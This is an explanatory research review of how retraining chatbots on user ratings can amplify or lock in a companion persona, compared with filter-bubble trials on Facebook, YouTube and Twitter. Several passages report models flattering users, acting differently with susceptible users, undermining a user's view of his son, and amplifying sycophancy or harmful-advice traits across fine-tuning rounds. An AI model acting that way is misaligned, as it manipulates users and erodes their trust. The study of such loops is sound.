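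Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (February 2026) by letting the company deploy a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In the example where the outcome is 0 for predictions of at least ½ and 1 for lower ones, no single prediction is stable. Suppose instead that the company predicts 0.499 half the time and 0.501 the other half. The outcomes are then 1 and 0 equally often, and the average squared error is 0.251. The best single prediction for those outcomes is ½, with an error of 0.25, so switching to it would barely reduce the error.

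Such mixtures come from *no-regret* methods. A method's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight, and a no-regret method drives the average regret per round towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among all the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people respond. If the loss has enough curvature, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret method. In the cut-off example, this makes the predictions approach ½ instead of swinging endlessly between 0 and 1.

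The drawback is that a company might have to deploy many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) reduced the number to roughly n log(1/ε), where n is the number of parameters and ε is how far from stable the mixture may be. The paper also shows that if ρ is at most 1, the company can replace the mixture this method finds with a single model by averaging the parameters.

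These results show that an approximately stable mixture always exists if the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards as the parameters change. In some cases, no mixture is exactly stable. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

If a chatbot used a mixture of models, the teacher might get Rosa one evening and a plain assistant the next. Each model in the mixture could still flatter users, because stability only means that the pooled ratings give the company no reason to switch to any other single model.

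### How much of this applies to large language models?

The convergence proofs don't fit large neural networks well. They require the loss to curve upwards in every direction as the parameters change, which a neural network's loss doesn't do. The distance between two models' parameters is also a poor measure of how differently the models behave, because networks with very different weights can give identical replies. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the second problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This describes a chatbot more naturally, because users see only its replies.

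The number of deployments required is also discouraging. For a reward model with a billion parameters, n log(1/ε) is more than a billion deployments, whereas Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. Even Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow fewer than two thousand a year. The bound covers the worst case, so real systems may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

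Hardt's recursion avoids some of these difficulties because it describes predictions rather than weights. It also holds for any number of kinds of reply. But it assumes that retraining can adjust the prediction for each kind independently, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training for warmth made models less accurate on questions unrelated to warmth, and a recursion for the companion bonus alone would leave out such side effects.

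A chatbot's feedback loop also contains two models. A reward model predicts ratings, and the company trains a chat model on those predictions. Users see only the chat model's replies. The feedback strength b therefore depends on how strongly the training optimizes for predicted ratings, how much room the chat model has left to change, and how users react to the result. All three can vary from round to round. Training barely changes how often a kind of reply appears when it is already very rare or nearly universal, so b should be small in both cases and largest in between, which a single fixed b can't describe.

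Hardt also assumes that the model can change how common each kind of user or request is, but can't eliminate any of them. That assumption fails if everyone who dislikes Rosa cancels their account, and the company then no longer has any ratings that could correct the model's predictions about them.

Measuring b in practice would tell us more than further theorems could. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated how borrowers would respond. For chatbots, Meta's reward model lost accuracy between versions, but that drop can't be used to estimate b because it may not reflect a change in users.

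Finally, the basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This is reasonable for drivers choosing a route each morning, but much less so for the teacher, who after a year of talking to Rosa may rate a plain assistant quite differently than he did on the first day.

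## Can the loop change its users and lock in one persona?

Lock-in becomes possible if a year with Rosa can change how the teacher rates replies. But one kind of reply can also become dominant without any user changing, so we first consider users whose tastes are fixed.

### What if tastes stay fixed?

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from whichever of their own outputs people pick. Image generators already produce such data. Midjourney, for example, shows four images for each request, and people choose one to enlarge. A public dataset contains the enlarged images.

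Suppose 30% of a chatbot's replies are companion-style. Users see two replies at a time and choose between them with a reward gap of 1, so a companion-style reply beats a plain one 73% of the time. The company then trains the next model to imitate the chosen replies. A chosen reply is companion-style if both candidates were, or if only one was and it won. If the old share is p, the new share is therefore

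p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.73.

This takes the share from 30% to 40%, then to 51%, 62% and 73%. After ten rounds it is 99%. If the preference were much weaker, with people choosing the companion-style reply only 52.5% of the time, reaching 99% would take about 110 rounds.

A company that started at 5% or 90% would also end up near 100%, so this is amplification without lock-in. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. They also show that when users choose among very many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with λ equal to t. The model can therefore drift far from the first version over many rounds, even if each round changes it only slightly.

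That anchor can come from *reference data*, which is training data from outside the loop, such as replies written by experts. In the table, 30% of the reference replies are companion-style.

| Reference data in each round | Share after 1 round | After 3 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 62% | 100% |
| 10% | 39% | 56% | 84% |
| Half | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| 90% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

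Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user favoured aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else after ten rounds. In a second test, the user favoured any image that a classifier could recognise with confidence. The classes still became increasingly uneven because some are easier to recognise, even though the user had no preference between classes. When real photographs made up two-thirds of each round's data, the classes stayed roughly even. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in similar tests that a small amount of real data may not be enough if some raters are trying to distort the model.

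### What if tastes follow the model?

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes move as well. They describe each kind of reply x by a list of features φ(x), such as how casual or technical it is, and users' taste by a matching list w. The better the two match, the higher the reward. Each round has two steps:

p(t+1)(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(t)(x) H(x)

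w(t+1) = (1 − β) w(t) + β × (average of φ(x) over the new model's replies).

In the first equation, p(t)(x) is the share of the model's replies that are of kind x, and H(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower that share. In the first round of the example above, H was 1.32 for companion-style replies. p_ref(x) is the share of x in the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' choices. In the second equation, users' taste moves a fraction β of the way towards what the model now produces.

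To see how this can cause lock-in, suppose there are only two kinds of reply, companion-style and plain, with no features in common. Users at first like both equally, β is 0.2, and there is no reference data. A user who came to like only one kind would have a reward gap of 1 in its favour. One company's first model gives 60% companion-style replies and another's gives 40%.

The first round of choices changes nothing, because users are indifferent. But the first company's users have seen more companion-style replies and now like them slightly better, so the next round favours those replies, which strengthens their preference further. After ten rounds, the share of companion-style replies is 76% at the first company and 24% at the second. After twenty, it is 99% and 1%. By then, the first company's users choose a companion-style reply 70% of the time, and the second's do so 30% of the time.

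Reference data can prevent this. If it makes up more than a fifth of each round and contains equal numbers of both kinds, both companies return to 50%.

Wei and colleagues call this outcome "winner lock-in". They prove that without reference data, every kind of reply has its own resting state, in which the model produces nothing else and users' taste matches it. They also prove that the loop will reach such a state if it starts close enough, but this condition is strict. If the kinds of reply have no features in common, the winner must already make up more than seven-eighths of the output, and users' taste must be close to it. Whatever the features, the required share is never below three-quarters. The theorem therefore covers only the last stretch of a takeover. The two-company example shows how a persona can get from 60% to 90%, but only for one simple case.

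The result also fails if two kinds of reply have the same features. If users respond in the same way to Rosa and to an equally warm character called Clara, their choices can't favor one over the other. The loop could then lock in a warm manner without locking in a name or a life story.

The experiments used two image generators and the smallest version of GPT-2, with a classifier standing in for the users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, one image generator's share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. GPT-2 wrote news items on four topics, and sport passed 90% in ten rounds when users initially preferred it. When reference data made up 90% of each round's images, the classes stayed close to even whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

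These are toy systems, and they barely test lock-in. The runs varied users' initial tastes but not the first model's output, so they show different users getting different models. Users' tastes also hardly changed. With β at 0.01, the original taste still made up 82% of the total after twenty rounds, so the results are close to those of Ferbach and colleagues with fixed tastes. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because users at first drifted towards the generator's even mix of classes. Drifting tastes can therefore protect variety for a while if the first model is varied enough.

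Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough reference data, the loop has only one resting state and reaches it from any start. But at the settings used in their experiments, the proof applies only if fewer than one example in ten billion is chosen by users. They acknowledge that their bounds assume the worst case, so the evidence that a realistic amount of reference data is enough comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

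### Do people's tastes follow what a chatbot produces?

This kind of lock-in depends on people coming to like whatever the model gives them. Wei and colleagues support this assumption with studies of AI writing assistants. For one of these, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and shifted their answers to a survey afterwards.

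*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more judging and developing the ideas it suggested. If Rosa suggests that the teacher's son is selfish, the teacher may likewise start looking for examples instead of asking himself whether it's true.

This is good evidence that a model can change what people think about a topic, at least briefly. It is only indirect evidence about personas, because someone can adopt a chatbot's opinion of social media without coming to like its manner. Style can spread too. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that AI suggestions pull people's writing towards Western norms. But someone can write like a model while using it without coming to prefer it.

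How long such changes last probably depends on the attitude. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in writing with AI, cites research in which examples that contradict a stereotype briefly reduced people's implicit biases but rarely changed them meaningfully. Weakly held views are easier to change. A preference for one chatbot's manner over another's may well be weak at first and stronger after a year of regular conversations.

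Lock-in is harder if part of users' original taste persists. The drift equation gradually erases that taste, whereas Hardt's recursion retains a stable signal. Suppose people start with a mild dislike of companion-style replies, represented by a reward gap of −0.5, and only a fraction m of their taste can change. Even if the chatbot produces only companion-style replies, the gap can rise only to −0.5(1 − m) + m, which is positive only if m is above one third. Below that threshold, plain replies win whatever mix of replies the company starts with. Above it, the companion persona can sustain itself among people who would originally have rejected it.

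People may also move away from what they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model recommendations on the assumption that people interpret new content in line with their existing tastes. Someone who likes an item moves towards it, and someone who dislikes it moves away, in proportion to the strength of the feeling. In symbols, if q lists the item's features and s is the size of the step, the new taste points in the direction of

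w + s (w · q) q.

Suppose s is 0.5 and a user's match with a companion persona is 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. After five exposures, the match rises to 0.84. For a user who starts at −0.2, it falls to −0.84. The persona has turned a mildly interested user into a fan and a mildly doubtful one into an opponent, but their average rating hasn't changed. In one version of the theory, people also become less sensitive over time, which would make the first chatbot someone uses matter most. These figures come from a theory of how tastes might change, not from measurements, but the theory is about as plausible as the assumption that everyone drifts towards the AI model.

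Users might also tire of a persona. If tastes in the two-company example moved towards whatever users saw less of, at the same rate as before, both companies would drift back to 50%, overshooting slightly on the way. Both effects could occur in the same person. The teacher could tire of Rosa's pet phrases while growing more attached to being asked about his day, and training would then replace the phrases but keep the questions.

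The most ambitious attempt to find the whole loop in real data is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They study beliefs, and they use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their theory, users tell a model what they believe, the model combines their beliefs and passes the result back, and users treat it as independent evidence. Everyone therefore counts their own opinion more than once. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

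(number of users) × (weight the model gives each user) × (weight each user gives the model) > 1.

A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, the product of the two weights and the number of users exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1. This low threshold depends on the model adding up users' confidence. If the model averaged their views instead, it would give each of the 100 users a weight of about 0.01, and the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. They also point out that fact-checking and sources of model ability other than users could pull the group back towards the truth.

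They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small GPT-4.1 model. The copies held opinions on four topics, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The authority was another copy of the same model, so part of the convergence may reflect how these models respond to instructions to trust an expert.

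For real data, the researchers used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, and checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new model version. It did at all three switches they could test. But over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

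Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for different tasks, and other things may have changed around the same dates. They also assume, without having seen the training data, that new versions had learned from users like those on the site. They measured the range of ideas people bring to a chatbot, so even a firm result wouldn't show whether people had come to prefer a friendlier chatbot.

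### Could a persona lock in because people leave?

The ratings can also change while everyone's tastes stay the same, if people who dislike the persona stop using the product. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyse this for groups of users whom a model serves unequally well. For each group,

users next round = (users now) × (fraction who stay) + newcomers,

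and the fraction who stay falls as the model's loss for that group rises. A company that minimises average loss fits its model to the larger group. More of the smaller group then leave, so they count for even less in the next average.

Suppose some people want a companion and others want a plain assistant, and 50 of each join every round. The company sets its share of companion-style replies, c, to the share of companion-seekers among its current users. The loss is (1 − c)² for companion-seekers and c² for the others. A fraction 0.9 × e^(−loss) of each group stays. The e^(−loss) term comes from a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, and the 0.9 allows for people who leave for unrelated reasons.

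If a company starts with 300 companion-seekers and 200 other users, companion-seekers make up 69% of its users after ten rounds and eventually settle at 79%. If the starting numbers are reversed, they settle at 21%. This is lock-in, even though no individual has changed and newcomers are always evenly split. The company could discover the problem by asking newcomers what they want before the dissatisfied ones leave, which it couldn't do in the example with drifting tastes.

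This route doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so evidence from writing assistants doesn't bear on it. The Agnes AI experiment is more relevant. Its relational persona increased social sessions far more than task sessions, which would shift later ratings towards companionship, but it showed no sign of driving task-minded people away. Departures would change the mix of users more where people can easily switch to a rival, and less where an employer chooses the chatbot.

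### What if models train on each other's outputs?

People post their conversations with AI models online, and developers use one model's output to train another. A persona could therefore spread to a product whose own users never asked for it.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can also disrupt the link between what users choose and what they get. They trained two image generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and the other with simulated users who preferred cool ones. Half of each round's data was real, and the other half was images that users had chosen. They then gave the first generator more of these chosen images. This moved it closer to its own users' taste when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the second generator. In a setting where the proportion was higher, the extra images moved it further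 away, because they also brought in more of the other users' taste.

A change to the first model can also affect that model indirectly, by altering the second model, whose outputs go back into the first. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a change that should have raised the first model's score by 1 lowers it by 0.5 once the second model has responded. With those numbers, however, ordinary retraining would move the models away from the resting point, so the loop wouldn't settle there.

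Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough real data in each round, the two models settle at a single stable point, as one model would. In their experiments, which they describe as "stress tests and existence proofs", some of the generated images became almost a single colour. The results show that training on more user-chosen data can backfire, but not how often this happens with commercial chatbots.

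In another experiment, they took two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, and trained each entirely on the other's kind of material. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, while its scores on the other model's texts improved. A company that tested its office assistant only on office work could likewise miss a companion persona that the assistant had picked up from another product's users.

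## What did tests of filter bubbles find?

Most of the evidence on lock-in in chatbots comes from theory and simulations. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see online, have used a similar feedback loop for much longer, and researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of users. When researchers changed the recommendations, this changed what people saw and sometimes how long they stayed on the platform, but it hardly changed their political attitudes within a few months. These results are a reason to doubt that a chatbot quickly reshapes its users' tastes, but they are much weaker evidence against amplification, which doesn't require tastes to change.

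### Bubbles, echo chambers and ranking

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term *filter bubble* around 2010 to describe the separate world of information that personalised filters create for each user. In one of Pariser's examples, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results included links about the revolution, and the other's had none.

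An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people keep hearing their own views. They can create one without any algorithm by following only people who agree with them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines filter bubbles and echo chambers more narrowly. It uses "filter bubble" for a system showing someone a limited range of items, and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on that person's interests. Under these definitions, a system can create a filter bubble without changing the person's interests.

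Ranking can also favour some posts for everybody. If a feed shows angry posts first to all its users, it promotes anger without dividing people into separate bubbles. Researchers often call this amplification too, but they compare two feeds at the same moment, such as a ranked one and a chronological one, rather than successive versions of a model.

People worry about filter bubbles because of how recommenders learn. Suppose the teacher with the lemon tree watches a video about pruning. The site records the click, retrains its model and shows him more gardening videos. He can click only on what he sees, so the next batch of data contains even more gardening. He might have enjoyed a chess video just as much, but the site never showed him one.

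### Why did researchers expect trouble?

In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is σ(μ). Each time the site shows the item, a click changes μ by a small step δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. The average change is therefore

δ σ(μ) − δ (1 − σ(μ)) = δ (2σ(μ) − 1).

If δ is positive, this has the same sign as μ, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to grow stronger, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. With δ at 0.01, the largest step in the simulation, someone who clicks 73% of the time would click about 83% of the time after seeing the item 100 times, and 99% after 500.

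Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item can become extreme under much more general conditions, provided that the site keeps showing the item. Under the mildest conditions, interest is certain to move arbitrarily far from its starting point at some time, but it may come back. If there is also a steady push away from the middle, interest eventually moves away and does not return.

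The recommender mostly affects how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each of which chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon narrowed to the same few items. The fifth chose at random, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly sped up the drift, because it more quickly uncovered items the user could get hooked on. More noise slowed the drift. The best protection was to keep exploring while adding new items to the pool at a steady rate, so that no single item came up too often.

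*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) found a different problem, which arises even if tastes never change. Its 100 simulated users chose items partly by taste and partly by position in the list. For a user to choose the tenth item over the first, it had to appeal to them more than six times as much.

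When the researchers trained a recommender only once, similar users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike. When they retrained it at every step on all the data so far, the choices kept becoming more alike, beyond what ideal recommendations would have produced, and users were no better off. In general, the more a user's choices converged with those of similar users, the less that user benefited. Across the whole population, choices converged most under a recommender that gave everyone the same list of popular items.

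So a feedback loop that changes people's tastes could drive them apart, each towards their own extreme, while a loop that doesn't change their tastes could still make them behave more alike. Pariser's filter bubble resembles the first kind of loop, and most of the large trials looked for the political effects of filter bubbles.

### Trials on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some consenting users the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked feed, for three months. A news story, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), reported around 40,000 volunteers.

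People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested echo chambers more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which studied 23,377 Facebook users in the United States. For about half of them, Facebook spent three months demoting everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The table compares the resulting feeds with the chronological feed, using chronological feed figures from Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

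| Source of posts in the Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Newest first | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |

Ranking does not seem to be the main reason people saw so much content from their own side. Switching it off reduced the share of content from like-minded sources by less than six percentage points, probably because people had chosen most of the friends and pages in their feeds. Complete bubbles were also uncommon. Only about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

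Demoting like-minded sources had no measurable effect on any of eight main measures of political attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility towards the other party. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. None of the 272 subgroup effects they checked was statistically significant. Participants partly counteracted the change by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw.

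A third experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This reduced the political news they saw, but Iyer reports no significant difference in polarisation.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that Facebook's ranking during the experiment differed from its usual ranking. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not mention them in their report. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%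 during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and the two measures were comparable, the normal feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, rather than 41% less. This estimate is rough because the periods and definitions differ. The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking ordinarily protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the attitude results, especially those of Nyhan and colleagues, who compared two groups that both had ranked feeds.

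Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. However, the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

### Tests on YouTube

Critics feared that YouTube led viewers down a *rabbit hole*, in which recommendations become more extreme the longer someone watches. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this with automated accounts (bots) in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The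 others followed YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always choosing the top video in the sidebar.

Across 125 histories, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, whom the researchers had over-sampled.

In a second experiment, bots that had watched far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, particularly for bots with a long far-right history.

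This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not driving most partisan viewing at the time. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results don't settle what happened earlier. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of a person's tastes from the effect of the algorithm, because recommendations had probably influenced the histories that the bots copied. And bots have no tastes, so they can't show whether recommendations change a viewer's tastes.

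For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations. A slanted version mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one, while a balanced version offered two from each side.

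The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people to videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and also found no substantial effect. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out gradual change or effects on a small, susceptible group. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

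### Do people want what they engage with?

A recommender can also serve people badly without changing their attitudes, by showing them things they click on but don't want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

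| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, which was how the company measured success. But people wanted the political tweets the ranking selected less than the ones they would otherwise have seen.

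This is the closest parallel to training a chatbot on deployment ratings. Continuing a conversation is like lingering on a tweet, while giving a thumbs-up is more like saying that one wants to see more of the same, so thumbs-up data might seem safer to train on. Milli and colleagues explored the Twitter equivalent by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted, then keeping the top ten.

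Selecting tweets by asking people what they wanted produced a feed that was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but that also agreed with them more. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings instead of conversation length might likewise discourage tricks that merely keep people talking, but it might still reward sycophancy, as explicit ratings did in the quarrel experiments. The parallel isn't exact, because participants in the Twitter study considered each tweet in a survey, whereas someone who taps thumbs-up may do so on impulse. The re-ranked feeds also drew on only about 20 tweets, around half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so few civil tweets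 from opponents may have been available.

### Why do the simulations and the trials disagree?

Chaney and colleagues predicted that repeated retraining would make people's choices more alike. The trials mostly measured political attitudes, and none tested whether users' choices converged as the system retrained, so their results conflict with the prediction less than they seem to.

The trials were also short. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, seeing an item five times would raise the chance of a click only from 73.1% to 73.6%, even with the largest step size. If real interests changed that slowly, an experiment with five videos would find nothing, although the effect could be large after a few years. But the researchers chose the step size, so the simulation isn't evidence of how fast real interests change.

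Most participants had also used the platforms long before the trials began. If years of like-minded posts had already fixed their views, three months with fewer such posts might not change them, and the trial would find no effect even though the posts had shaped those views. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They also note that increasing like-minded content might have a larger effect than reducing it, but they didn't test this for ethical reasons.

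Jiang and colleagues' simulated user reacts only to what the recommender shows, while a real Facebook user also watches television, talks to friends and decides whom to follow. Political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed was a small change to that person's political information.

Effects on a whole platform are the hardest to detect. Suppose ranking rewards angry posts, so people learn to write more of them, and more appear in every feed, including chronological ones. A trial comparing two users of the same platform would find no difference in anger between them, although both might have been calmer if the platform had never ranked posts. Milli and colleagues note that this limitation applies to both their own study and the Facebook trials. To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feeds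 of whole communities or separate platforms.

### What carries over to chatbots?

A recommender typically estimates each user's tastes and picks from things other people have made. A chatbot writes its own replies and uses the same weights for all its users. If the teacher likes gardening videos and his neighbour likes football, a video site can show each man what he likes. But if a chatbot company pools their ratings and the model has no information that distinguishes the two men, training has to produce one manner for both.

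Suppose 60% of ratings come from people who prefer companion-style replies and 40% from people who prefer plain ones, and each person picks the kind they prefer 73% of the time. Overall, companion-style replies then beat plain ones in 55% of comparisons. If the company keeps training the model on the chosen replies, without reference data, the share of companion-style replies rises from 30% to 32% in the first round and passes 99% after about 60 rounds. The people who prefer plain replies then get a persona they don't want, whereas a recommender could have kept showing them what they prefer.

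Training on pooled user ratings most resembles the recommender in Chaney and colleagues' simulation that gave everyone the same list of popular items. It is therefore more likely to produce one common persona than a separate one for each user.

But chatbots do adapt to the person they are talking to. Williams and colleagues' model learned to behave differently with susceptible users, and memory can bring Rosa back in a new conversation. More personalisation makes a chatbot more like a recommender and private personas more likely. These would probably build on the common persona, since the same weights produce them all.

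YouTube adjusts quickly when a user's viewing changes. An AI model's memory is similar, since the teacher can delete it, but the comparison doesn't hold for training, which he can't undo from his own account.

The Facebook trials may have found so little partly because politics made up a small share of people's feeds, whereas a chatbot's manner is present in every reply. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, a user's interest in an item can become extreme when the system shows it on every visit. A default persona is like such an item, but this outcome would still require people's liking for the persona to be self-reinforcing.

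The trials make lock-in through changed tastes somewhat less plausible, at least over a few months. They provide little evidence about amplification through pooled ratings. They also don't test whether users who dislike a persona leave, because they follow existing users for a few months and aren't designed to measure how the mix of users changes over years.

A direct test would need separate models. A company could randomly divide its users into groups, give some groups a warmer starting model than others, and retrain each model only on its own group's ratings. If the models that started warmer were still warmer after many rounds, and the gap had stopped shrinking, that would be strong evidence of lock-in. An ordinary A/B test can't provide this evidence if the company then pools both groups' ratings to train the next model.

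## Has a persona been seen to grow over successive models?

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a chatbot's persona through several rounds of training on its own users' ratings. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments with simulated preferences and from OpenAI's accounts of two habits that grew in ChatGPT. In the experiments, traits grew reliably when each round rewarded the newest model's habits and continued training from its weights, but they usually persisted or faded when each model only imitated the previous one.

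### Do models become more extreme by training on their own output?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a persona grows over successive models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave open models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples, then trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), contempt for humanity, a tendency to give harmful advice ("misalignment"), pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a mystical and effusive manner ("bliss").

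Bliss is the closest of these to a companion persona. In one training example, a user says they feel invisible, and the reply, in the voice of "the Flame", is that the two of them are "a dyad against forgetting".

After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later,

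(trait score of the new model) − (trait score of the first model with the trait) ≥ 15.

A model that started at 40 would therefore have to reach 55. A smaller rise could easily be noise in the scoring.

The researchers compared three ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's replies to people asking for advice. In document training, it imitated free-form texts instead, to simulate training on AI-written web pages. The third method was direct preference optimisation, in which the preferred reply in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model.

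| What each new model learned from | Where each round started | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's replies | Original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Its predecessor's documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Its predecessor's documents | Latest model | Did not grow significantly |
| Preference for its predecessor's replies | Latest model | Grew in most runs for some traits |
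| Preference for its predecessor's replies | Original model | Mostly did not grow |

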